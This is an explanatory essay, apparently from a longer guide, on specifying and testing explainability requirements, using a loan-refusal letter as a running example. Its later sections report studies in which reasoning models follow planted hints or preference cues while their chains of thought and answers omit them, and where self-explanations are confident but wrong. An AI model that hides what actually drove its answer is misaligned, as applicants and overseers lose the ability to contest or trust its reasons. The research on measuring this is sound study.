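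The lender may also be able to reduce the need for the explanation. Obaidi and colleagues distinguish three responses to an explanation need: replying to the user, building an explanation into the software, and changing the system so that fewer people need one. The lender could show every applicant her figures and ask her to confirm them before the model runs. She might then catch the 45 before it led to a refusal. The letter would still be necessary, because a clerk could mistype a figure after she had confirmed it.

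### Correct about what?

In August 2026, Leue and colleagues started with explainability as an overall requirement for systems that explain themselves and derived nine more from it. The system must be able to produce explanations. These must help people understand, have suitable presentation and content, and be both correct and helpful, a combination the paper calls "goodness". The system should also be able to adjust the timing and scope of its explanations, and it needs models of itself, its users and its surroundings from which to derive them.

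Leue and colleagues then built two of these requirements into the definition of an explanation. Köhl's team had required an explanation to make people understand, while a later definition, by Chazette, required only that it contribute to their understanding. The new definition requires "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to understanding, which makes testing part of what an explanation is. Any measurable contribution would satisfy it, however small, so a lender would still need a figure such as the 80% in L2.

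"Provably correct" is harder to apply. Suppose a letter states a debt ratio of 45%, which is the figure the model used, but the applicant's true ratio is 40%. The letter is correct about the model but wrong about the applicant. She needs it to be correct about the model, because a letter that gave her true ratio would hide the mistake. L1 avoids the problem by specifying the figures "that the model used". For a large neural network, proving that an explanation matches the model may be infeasible, and Leue and colleagues say that complete correctness is a problem for models of the surroundings. They checked their list against two invented traffic scenarios, without any users.

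### Conflicts with other requirements

*Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), a review of research in the field, reports that explanation requirements can conflict with security, cost and precision. It also reports a proposal by Köhl and colleagues to map such conflicts in a softgoal interdependency graph, a diagram of how different qualities help or harm one another. The Daimler Truck practitioners found these diagrams useful for discussing trade-offs but hard to manage. For the loan letter, a small table does the same job:

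| What the lender discloses | Accuracy | Privacy | Trade secrets | Gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The figures the model used | No effect | A joint debt may reveal a partner's finances | Reveals the inputs | Reveals which facts to misstate |
| Counterfactuals | No effect | Little extra risk | Can reveal the whole rule of a simple model | Reveals how far to misstate them |
| A formula she can work out by hand | Rules out complicated models, which may be more accurate | Little extra risk | Reveals everything | Lets anyone calculate a winning application |

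The conflict with accuracy therefore depends on what the lender promises. L1 and L2 work with any model. A promise that applicants can recompute their own scores would restrict the choice of model, but the lender might lose little accuracy if Rudin is right about data of this kind.

Chen and Storchan (2021), in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, warn that people who collect enough feature attributions or counterfactuals can reconstruct parts of a confidential model. But a lender with a simple rule may gain little secrecy by withholding explanations, because customers may find the rule without them. Chase refused credit cards to people who had opened five or more in the previous 24 months, and customers discovered this "5/24 rule" by comparing who got a card and who didn't.

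Applicants and loan officers can game the figures in L1 only if the lender accepts them without evidence, so the lender could add a separate requirement that staff check each input against a document. Suppliers can game requirements too. If the lender asked for "the most important inputs according to SHAP", a supplier could manipulate the ranking by changing how the model treats combinations of inputs that never occur in practice. Chen and Storchan cite several demonstrations of this. L1 is harder to game this way because a tester compares the letter with stored figures.

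### What the standards add

The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes approaches and methods for meeting different groups' objectives for the explainability of machine-learning models and AI systems. Standards bodies use technical specifications when a subject isn't ready for a full international standard. The lender can look for suitable methods in TS 6254, but still has to decide what its applicants need and how many of them must succeed.

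IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, is closer to an acceptance criterion because it defines testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. However, a system can provide the information a level requires without anyone checking whether a particular applicant can use it to find a mistake. Leue and colleagues cite the standard as a sign that people recognise the need for common rules, but they still see no universally applicable guide to building explainable systems.

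### Meeting the criterion and missing the need

Once an organisation measures something, its staff have a reason to improve the measured result, whether or not they improve what it is meant to represent. For instance, a letter can pass an audit under the American rule on principal reasons and still leave the clerk's mistake hidden. A lender with a target for reading ease could meet it by removing all the figures.

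Practitioners at Daimler Truck who checked their requirements often discussed whether the wording was clear and neglected whether the explanations would help anyone understand or decide. Their requirements were mostly vague and had no measurable criteria to distract them, so this doesn't seem to support the objection. Habiba and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to that vagueness. People seem to check whatever is easiest to check, so a lender that gave up on numbers would probably end up debating the wording of its letter too.

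A better safeguard is to make the test as similar as possible to what the applicant has to do. L2 does this, but the lender could still cheat, for example by always planting the error in the debt ratio and printing that line in bold. Someone outside the team that writes the letters should therefore choose the errors and vary them. The lender should also record the original need beside the requirement, and each year compare a random sample of refused applications with the applicants' documents. If it finds many wrong figures that nobody reported, the letter isn't helping applicants find errors, even if it passed the test.

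Some needs have no good measure. An applicant may want to know why the lender thinks it fair to count years in the job, even though this disadvantages young people. A test can show whether she understood the lender's reason, but not whether the reason is good. The lender could require a named reviewer from outside the lending department to assess the reason in writing and publish the assessment. A tester can only confirm that the review took place, but applicants, advisers and regulators could read the assessment and disagree with it.

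## Whether an explanation is true to the model

A tester can check L1 because the lender stores the figures the model used. If the letter also gives reasons for the refusal, the tester may have nothing to compare them with, because a neural network doesn't store reasons for its outputs. Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes.

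### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a system with an extra component trained on human explanations to write one for each result. These explanations sound like a person's reasons regardless of what the model computed.

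A faithful explanation can sound absurd. Suppose a lender's neural network has learned that people who fill in the form in capital letters repay less often. "You wrote in capitals" might be the true reason for a refusal, but few applicants would believe it.

People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by how good it looks, because they don't know how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if they did, they wouldn't need the explanation. Even an unfaithful explanation can improve users' decisions, so better decisions don't prove faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would distrust the highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasons.

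Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. In a local approximation like LIME's, each percentage point of the refused loan applicant's debt ratio lowers her probability of repayment by 1.98 percentage points. Cutting her ratio from 45% to 42.5% would therefore raise the probability from 45% to 50%, which matches the model. Cutting it to zero would raise the probability to an impossible 134%, whereas the model gives 97%.

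### Removing the inputs

The most direct test is to take away the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes:

1. Run the model on one case and record the output.
2. Replace the highest-ranked inputs with neutral values, such as averages, and run it again. A large change supports the explanation.
3. Restore those inputs, neutralise all the others, and run it once more. If the output stays close to the original, the highest-ranked inputs were enough to produce it.

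The attribution in the first section ranked the refused applicant's debt ratio highest. Replacing her 45% with the average of 35% raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.65, while an average time in the job raises it to 0.60 and an average income to 0.57, so the ranking passes. But if she keeps her debt ratio and gets an average income and job record, her probability is 0.71 and the lender approves the loan, so a letter that gave only her debts as the reason would pass step 2 but fail step 3.

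The test can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same result. For example, a lender might refuse anyone with a debt ratio above 42.5% *or* less than three years in the job. If an applicant fails both criteria, neutralising either input alone would not change the refusal, so a tester who tried one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Neutral values can also create cases unlike any the model learned from, such as an average income combined with a millionaire's mortgage. The output may then change because the case is strange. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a remedy called "remove and retrain", in which the tester trains the model again without the inputs being tested. But an outside auditor often can't retrain a lender's model, and the retrained model is not the one that refused the applicant.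 Chen and Storchan point out that scoring an explanation over every possible combination of inputs similarly gives too much weight to combinations that never occur.

### Randomising the weights

Some explanations depend on the case and hardly at all on the model. A tester can detect them by replacing the model's weights with random numbers and producing the explanation again. If the new explanation looks the same as the original, the original can't have described what the model had learned.

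Suppose a supplier's method ranks inputs by how unusual the applicant's figures are. For the refused applicant, it might put debt ratio first, then years in the job, then income. This order matches the correct attributions, and a loan officer would find it sensible. The tester then changes the weights for income, debt ratio and years in the job to 0.01, −0.02 and −0.3. The correct attributions become −0.1, −0.2 and +0.9, so her short time in the job counts strongly in her favour. The supplier's ranking stays the same because the method does not use the weights.

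An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong. If a programming error reversed the sign of every attribution, the attributions would still change with the model's weights, but the lender would tell applicants that their debts had helped their applications.

### Planting a known cause

A tester can also try the explanation method on a model whose reasons she already knows. For instance, she could invent borrowers whose repayment depends only on their debt ratio, train a model on them, confirm that it ignores the other inputs, and check whether the method identifies the debt ratio as the basis for the model's predictions.

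However, causes that researchers plant in a model are usually simpler than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three tools that read the internal activity of language models. All three had helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen's team tested them on odd behaviours that had arisen by themselves, asking an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that had only read the conversation. One tool's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit had an effect.

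### The choice of baseline

A lender with a perfectly faithful method still has to choose a baseline, the case or group it compares the applicant with. Suppose the baseline is an applicant with an income of 55, a debt ratio of 42 and 4 years in the job, which together give a score of 1.19.

| Input | Share against the average applicant | Share against the comparison applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
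| Income | −0.5 | 0.05 × (40 − 55) = −0.75 |
| Debt ratio | −0.8 | −0.08 × (45 − 42) = −0.24 |
| Years in job | −0.6 | 0.2 × (2 − 4) = −0.4 |
| Total gap in score | −1.9 | −1.39 |

The principal reason is now the refused applicant's income, though neither she nor the model has changed. Both columns are exactly true to the model, so no test of faithfulness could rank one above the other. One column explains why she scored lower than people usually do, and the other explains why she scored lower than this one person.

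The way a developer divides up the inputs can also change the principal reason. If the model took in income twice, once per month and once per year, and each version had half the effect, each would get a share of −0.375 in the right-hand column, and years in the job, at −0.4, would become the principal reason. Chen and Storchan report the same weakness in SHAP, which makes identical inputs look less important by splitting the credit between them.

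A deployer can therefore choose or shape explanations to its own advantage. An explanation requirement should specify the baseline and method before anyone sees the results, and the baseline should suit the user's question. An applicant who asks why she missed the threshold will learn more from a comparison with people who just reached it than from either column above.

### When methods disagree

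Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. When comparing explanations, the interviewees rarely used the raw numbers, which are on different scales. They looked at which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the result.

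Krishna's team turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the proportion of the top *k* inputs that two explanations share. For the two columns in the table, it is 0 when *k* is 1 and 1/2 when *k* is 2, because their top two inputs have only years in the job in common. But all the signs agree, so an auditor who checked only the signs would find no disagreement.

Researchers tested six explanation methods on four data sets and found that the explanations often disagreed, whatever the type of model. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

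When two explanation methods disagree, both may be right if they measure different things, but at least one must be wrong if they estimate the same quantity against the same baseline. A data scientist should find out which case applies before choosing a method. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would reduce confusion, but methods can agree and still be wrong, so the lender would still need to test them.

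### Rudin's case for simple models

A lender could avoid much of this testing by using a model that people can follow directly, such as the loan formula, which is its own explanation. Rudin argues that organisations should use such models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a complicated model everywhere would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the model's decisions for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group she is in.

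This is a strong argument against simplified copies of a model, but it doesn't rule out every post-hoc explanation. A single statement about a neural network can be completely true. If the lender used one, it could still add this requirement:

> L3. The refusal letter shall state the highest debt ratio at which the lender would have approved the application with the other figures unchanged, or that no ratio would have been low enough.
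>
> *Acceptance criterion:* In 200 test refusals, the model approves the application at the stated ratio and refuses it at every higher ratio tested, in steps of 0.1 points. If the letter states that no ratio would have been low enough, the model refuses the application at every ratio tested.

A supplier's claim that its model is inherently interpretable also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention, a mechanism in language models that weights the words of the input. Some researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until others produced evidence that they might not be faithful to the model.

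The main objection to Rudin is that simple models may be less accurate. Krishna and colleagues note that deep neural networks often outperform them. A lender with a less accurate model turns away more people who would have repaid, and understanding the reasons does little to help them. The rule list that matched COMPAS in accuracy supports Rudin, but it used only a few meaningful inputs, whereas neural networks have done best with images and text. The lender can find out whether a simple model is less accurate on its own data by training both kinds of model on the same past borrowers and comparing their mistakes on other borrowers.

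The language models of 2025 and 2026 make the choice harder because they can do tasks that no simple model can, such as reading an applicant's letter. But the failure of Karvonen's three tools supports Rudin's doubts about explaining complicated models afterwards. For a loan decision based on three figures, her advice to use a simple model still seems right.

### Reasons that a language model writes

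A language model can produce its own explanations. Reasoning models write a chain of thought, which works through the problem before the answer. A lender that gave such a model a loan application might get back a refusal with several paragraphs of fluent reasons. But the same network produces those paragraphs, and nothing guarantees that they describe what led to the refusal. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that chains of thought can persuade people even when they are unfaithful to how the model reached its answer.

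The usual test plants a known cause in the prompt. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

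If the model switches and the text never mentions the hint, the text has left out something that affected the answer.

Other researchers cut the chain of thought short, replace it with dots or insert an error, and check whether the answer changes. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, that step wasn't a reason for it. The result may not carry over to other tasks. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), how much the written reasoning affects the answer depends on how difficult the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer, and that models often keep writing long after their answer is settled. Faithful reasoning on hard science questions is therefore weak evidence of faithful reasoning on routine loan applications.

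### From the 2025 study to the models of 2026

The best-known hint test is Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that in it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, though both models are now old.

In early 2026, Young gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and larger models did not do consistently better. Models acknowledged a hint about stolen answers 79.4% of the time, but a false reminder of their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate Anthropic reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

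Measured faithfulness depends heavily on how it is defined. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 answers in three ways. A keyword search found that 74.4% acknowledged the hint. Adding a panel of language models to judge the unclear cases raised this to 82.6%, while using a single, stricter model as the judge gave 69.7%. Rankings changed too. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with the stricter judge. The keyword search accepts any mention of the hint, whereas the stricter judge looks for signs that the answer relied on it. A requirement such as "the stated reasons shall be 80% faithful" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies how to score them.

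An applicant would probably see only the final answer, which is less informative than the chain of thought. In *Lie to Me*, a rough keyword count found the hint that had changed the result in about 87.5% of chains of thought but in only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used such hints any more, which would make the test useless. The post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. All thirty models tested, including Claude Fable 5, sometimes followed wrong hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed them comparatively often and rarely mentioned them. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the post's author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

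For many of the newest models, companies release only a summary of the chain of thought, which may leave out the hint even when the chain of thought mentions it. A lender that buys access to such a model also sees only the summary, so it can't tell whether an omission comes from the model or from the summary.

In practice, an influence is more likely to come from a document than from a professor's tip. A language model that prepares loan decisions might retrieve an email in which a branch manager complains about people who change jobs. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied such influences in 15 downloadable models, including some of the largest available. They placed signs of someone's preferences, such as political or ethical ones, either in the user's message or in material that a software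 tool had fetched. The signs were either plain summaries or raw emails and notes from which the model had to infer the preference.

Across the four combinations, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference. In all 15 models, the chain of thought was less likely to record the decision to follow the preference when the sign of it came from a tool rather than the user's message, and when the model had to infer it. One model recorded the decision at a rate 77 percentage points lower for tools than for messages. Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models, but in four of those this was mostly because the rate for messages fell. A lender shouldn't expect to fix the problem by telling the model to be open about its reasons.

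### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, and no readable text could cover them all. In their experiments with three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of chains of thought as unfaithful. But some of these chains of thought did affect the answer. With one model, replacing them with three dots changed the answer in roughly 20 to 40% of cases where the hint was a professor's opinion.

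Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models repeated attempts. Over 16 attempts, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, which they take as a sign that many omissions are due to limited space. But the models never mentioned hints hidden in the question's formatting, no matter how many attempts they had.

An explanation that leaves out a hint can still be true in what it does say. But a refused applicant gets only one letter. If the manager's email tipped the decision and the letter mentions only her debts, she can't object to the email. It makes little difference to her whether the letter is unfaithful or incomplete. A written requirement can avoid the dispute by specifying which influences the explanation must disclose.

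Accurate decisions don't show that a model's explanations are faithful to it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between the faithfulness of a chain of thought and the correctness of the answer. No single test can establish faithfulness either, since the tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

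### Checking a stated reason by changing it

A lender can test a particular reason without resolving these debates. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent with themselves, describes the principle of changing the factor that the chain of thought presents as decisive and seeing whether the model behaves accordingly.

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations this way on a large scale, using ordinary conversations. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that produces random numbers from 2 to 11, giving the range as 2 to 9. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code caused the error. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b". A complete investigation, with several such experiments, cost one or two dollars.

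If a language model refuses an applicant and gives her debt ratio as the reason, the lender could run the application 30 times unchanged and 30 times with a lower ratio. If the number of refusals hardly changes, the ratio probably didn't cause the refusal, unless another factor would have led to a refusal anyway. The lender should also remove details that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the manager's email or the applicant's name. If refusals become rarer, the explanation left out a cause. But this method can only detect influences that someone thinks to test.

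It would be safer to use the language model only to read the applicant's documents, and leave the decision to the loan formula. Young mentions a similar approach by Lyu and colleagues, in which a language model translates a question into program code and the code produces the answer. If the formula made the decision, the lender could give reasons that are true to it. The language model might still misread a payslip, so the applicant would need to see the figures it extracted.

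## Whether people understand an explanation

An applicant can fail to understand a refusal letter even if it accurately describes the model. To find out whether she understands it, the lender has to give her a task that uses the letter. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two such tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and a new input, and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output, and works out what would have to change for the model to produce a different one. Someone who understands a model should also notice when it makes a mistake.

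A lender could test a loan officer on all of these. Given the formula and an applicant with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 50% and one year in the job, he should predict an approval, because the score is 1 + 3 − 4 + 0.2 = 0.2. He should also be able to work out that a debt ratio above 52.5% would have led to a refusal. The lender could then show him an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 60% who has worked for 20 years at a factory that closes next month. The model predicts a 90% chance that she will repay. An officer who understands the model should see that 4 points of her score come from her years in a job she is about to lose.

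Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output from its inputs and the explanation. A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model's raw weights, which are perfectly faithful to the model but don't help a person predict its output.

### Feeling informed

People tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, so asking them whether they understood an explanation is much easier than testing them but less reliable. Psychologists call this error the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) credits work on it to Rozenblit and Keil (2002). The illusion also affects explanations of models. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research in which people rated their own understanding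 lower once they had to apply it.

People can also be satisfied with an uninformative explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for invented people to start claiming a Social Security pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group also got an informative explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. A second group got an uninformative one, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third got none. Then everyone did ten new cases without help.

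| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Empty explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The group given informative explanations did significantly better in the test than the group given empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that explained the answers. The informative group also did better than people given no explanation, but the difference was significant only for the bonuses people earned, not for their errors (p = 0.07).

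Ratings had some value in this study, since people who made smaller errors rated the practice session and the helpfulness of the explanations more highly. But this was true whichever explanation they had received, so the ratings reflected people's performance more than the explanation they had read. A lender that relied on a satisfaction survey could therefore easily choose an uninformative letter.

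Other studies also find that people's sense of how well they understand an explanation can differ from their test results. In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people found a transparent explanation more understandable than a feature attribution, but scored higher on tests of understanding with the attribution. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people understood what was stated in the explanations they found easiest, but did badly on questions about what those explanations left out. For example, an applicant who reads that a debt ratio of 42.5% would have been enough for approval may wrongly conclude that the lender refuses everybody above 42.5%, when someone with an income of 50 and two years in the job can have a ratio of up to 48.75%.

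Researchers still collect ratings of perceived understanding and trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that AI-written explanations of charts about a model raised both among 128 people, but such ratings can rise without any improvement in what people can do.

### Three levels of evaluation

Testing real applicants is slow and expensive, so researchers often use substitutes. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, which would look like this for the lender:

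| Level | Who does what | Example | What the lender has to assume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task | Refused applicants check their own letters | Little, if the test resembles normal use |
| Human-grounded | Lay people do a simplified task | Volunteers read a mock letter and predict the model's decision on a new case | Whatever helps volunteers with the simple task also helps applicants with the real one |
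| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part, and a formula scores the explanation | A program counts the inputs mentioned in the letter | Explanations with better scores are easier for people to use |

Doshi-Velez and Kim treat both lower assumptions as open questions. They recommend scoring explanations by formula mainly when earlier experiments with people have already validated that kind of model. Shymanski and colleagues also cast doubt on the assumption about simplified tasks, citing evidence that such tasks don't reliably predict how well people and AI systems will make decisions together.

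L2, the lender's requirement that applicants be able to find a wrong figure, falls between the top two levels. The task is realistic, but the participants are checking someone else's papers and have no loan at stake. For a real application, Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest comparing the system's explanations with ones that people have written. The lender could ask an experienced debt adviser to write a letter and see how many more errors readers find with it than with the system's letter.

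### The flat-price experiments

It seems obvious that people will understand a short, visible formula better than a long or hidden one, and that this will help them catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both ideas in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. They could always see eight facts about each flat, but the model used either two of them or all eight, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. The simplest version was

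price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same flats, and the researchers chose nearly all of them so that the two models' rounded predictions agreed. Differences in people's answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten flats. For each of twelve new flats, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who saw neither the formula nor a short list of inputs. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model alone was more accurate than people who adjusted its predictions.

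The last flat had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The researchers invented it to exploit the high value that the model puts on bathrooms. The formula prices it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too much. People who could see a formula corrected this *less* than people who couldn't. For a real, less odd flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, there was no significant difference in how far people departed from the model.

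| Experiment | People | What was different | Did seeing the formula make people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the American median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all the prices before they met the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the flat was unusual | Yes without the warning, no with it |

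Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. People who could predict the model's high price may instead have already fixed on it. That is probably not the whole explanation, because in the fourth experiment nobody had to predict the model's output and the formula still made people worse. The warning removed the effect, which is consistent with overload. So is the finding that the visible eight-input formula, the version with the most to read, produced the worst results on ordinary flats in the first two experiments. However, the experiments didn't measure attention directly.

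The participants were lay people paid a flat fee, regardless of how accurate their estimates were. Loan officers who use the same formula every day might stop being distracted by it. Still, the experiments show that people can be good at predicting a model and still miss its mistakes, so a lender has to test the two abilities separately. The experiments also suggest an easy improvement. The lender could flag unusual applications, ask the officer for an estimate first, and show the formula only when the officer wants it.

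### Predicting a language model from its explanations

Researchers have adapted the simulation task to language models. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues call an explanation precise if the model's answers to such related questions match what readers infer from it. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision on yes-or-no questions was about 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Precision didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make its explanations more informative.

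Readers can also score well because they would have guessed the answers without the explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) therefore asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers first without its explanations and then with them. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. A two-point gain in such a small study could well be chance, although Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help. The rise in confidence looks more like the illusion of explanatory depth. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer.

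The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar person who differed in at most two respects, with and without the first model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

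(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% achieves a third of the possible improvement. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure, and a model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models that gave the same answer.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

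Karvonen and colleagues got a less encouraging result with ordinary conversations, where two models' explanations did not help five predictor models at all. After the two models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Mayne's because the tasks were different. The kind of task also mattered in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. A loan application resembles Mayne's short lists of facts, so a lender has some reason to expect explanations to help.

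But Mayne's and Karvonen's predictors were language models, and it isn't clear that people would have learned as much from the explanations. Chen's team found that, on yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with trained human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. In Hong and Roth's study, which used untrained volunteers, the language model standing in for them matched their predictions only about 60% of the time, and language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. A lender could use language models to reject bad drafts of a letter, but it should still run the final test with applicants.

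### Different users need different tests

Predicting the model's output is a good test only for someone who has to anticipate its decisions. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 lay people to rate how much twelve criteria matter in different situations, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The averages for both groups together shift with the purpose:

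| Criterion | Finding out what a model can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The explanation is faithful | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| It is easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| It covers everything the model uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| It conveys how certain the model is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |

An auditor will accept a long, difficult explanation if it is complete, but a loan officer with a customer waiting will not. The lender could give the auditor a day to find a discriminatory rule that a tester has planted in a copy of the model, and give the officer two minutes to decide whether one result is reliable. In every situation, participants also gave high ratings to explanations that make their limits clear, but few existing methods produce such explanations.

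The survey collected opinions from a small sample, and people may behave differently when they use an explanation. The lay participants considered only an investment tool. The survey also left out contesting a decision, which a refused applicant who suspects an error wants to do. Still, the lender has a reason not to let experts answer on applicants' behalf, since lay people rated explanations tailored to their own needs at about 3.9 on average and experts rated them at 3.1.

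### How many people have to pass

L2 requires at least 80% of people to find a wrong figure in the mock letter. If the lender tests 100 people and 80 succeed, it still can't be confident that 80% of applicants would. A letter that works for only 75% of people would reach 80 successes about 15% of the time by luck. The lender can set a safer pass mark as follows:

1. Suppose the letter is no better than the limit, so that each person has an 80% chance of finding the error.
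2. Work out how likely each number of successes is. The probability of exactly k successes among 100 people is C(100, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(100 − k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 100.
3. Take the lowest pass mark that such a letter would reach no more than 5% of the time.

If exactly 80% of applicants would find the error, a test of 100 people would produce at least 86 successes 8.0% of the time and at least 87 successes 4.7% of the time. The pass mark at the 5% level is therefore 87. If at least 87 people succeed, the lender has shown at that level that more than 80% of applicants like them would find the error.

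A good letter can also fail by bad luck. One that works for 90% of people passes about 88% of the time, and one that works for 85% passes only about a third of the time. The lender should therefore aim well above 80% when it designs the letter, or test more people. L2 also allows at most 5% of people with a correct letter to report an error, and the same method gives a pass mark for that:

| What the lender wants to show | People tested | Pass mark | Chance that a good letter passes |
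| --- | --- | --- | --- |
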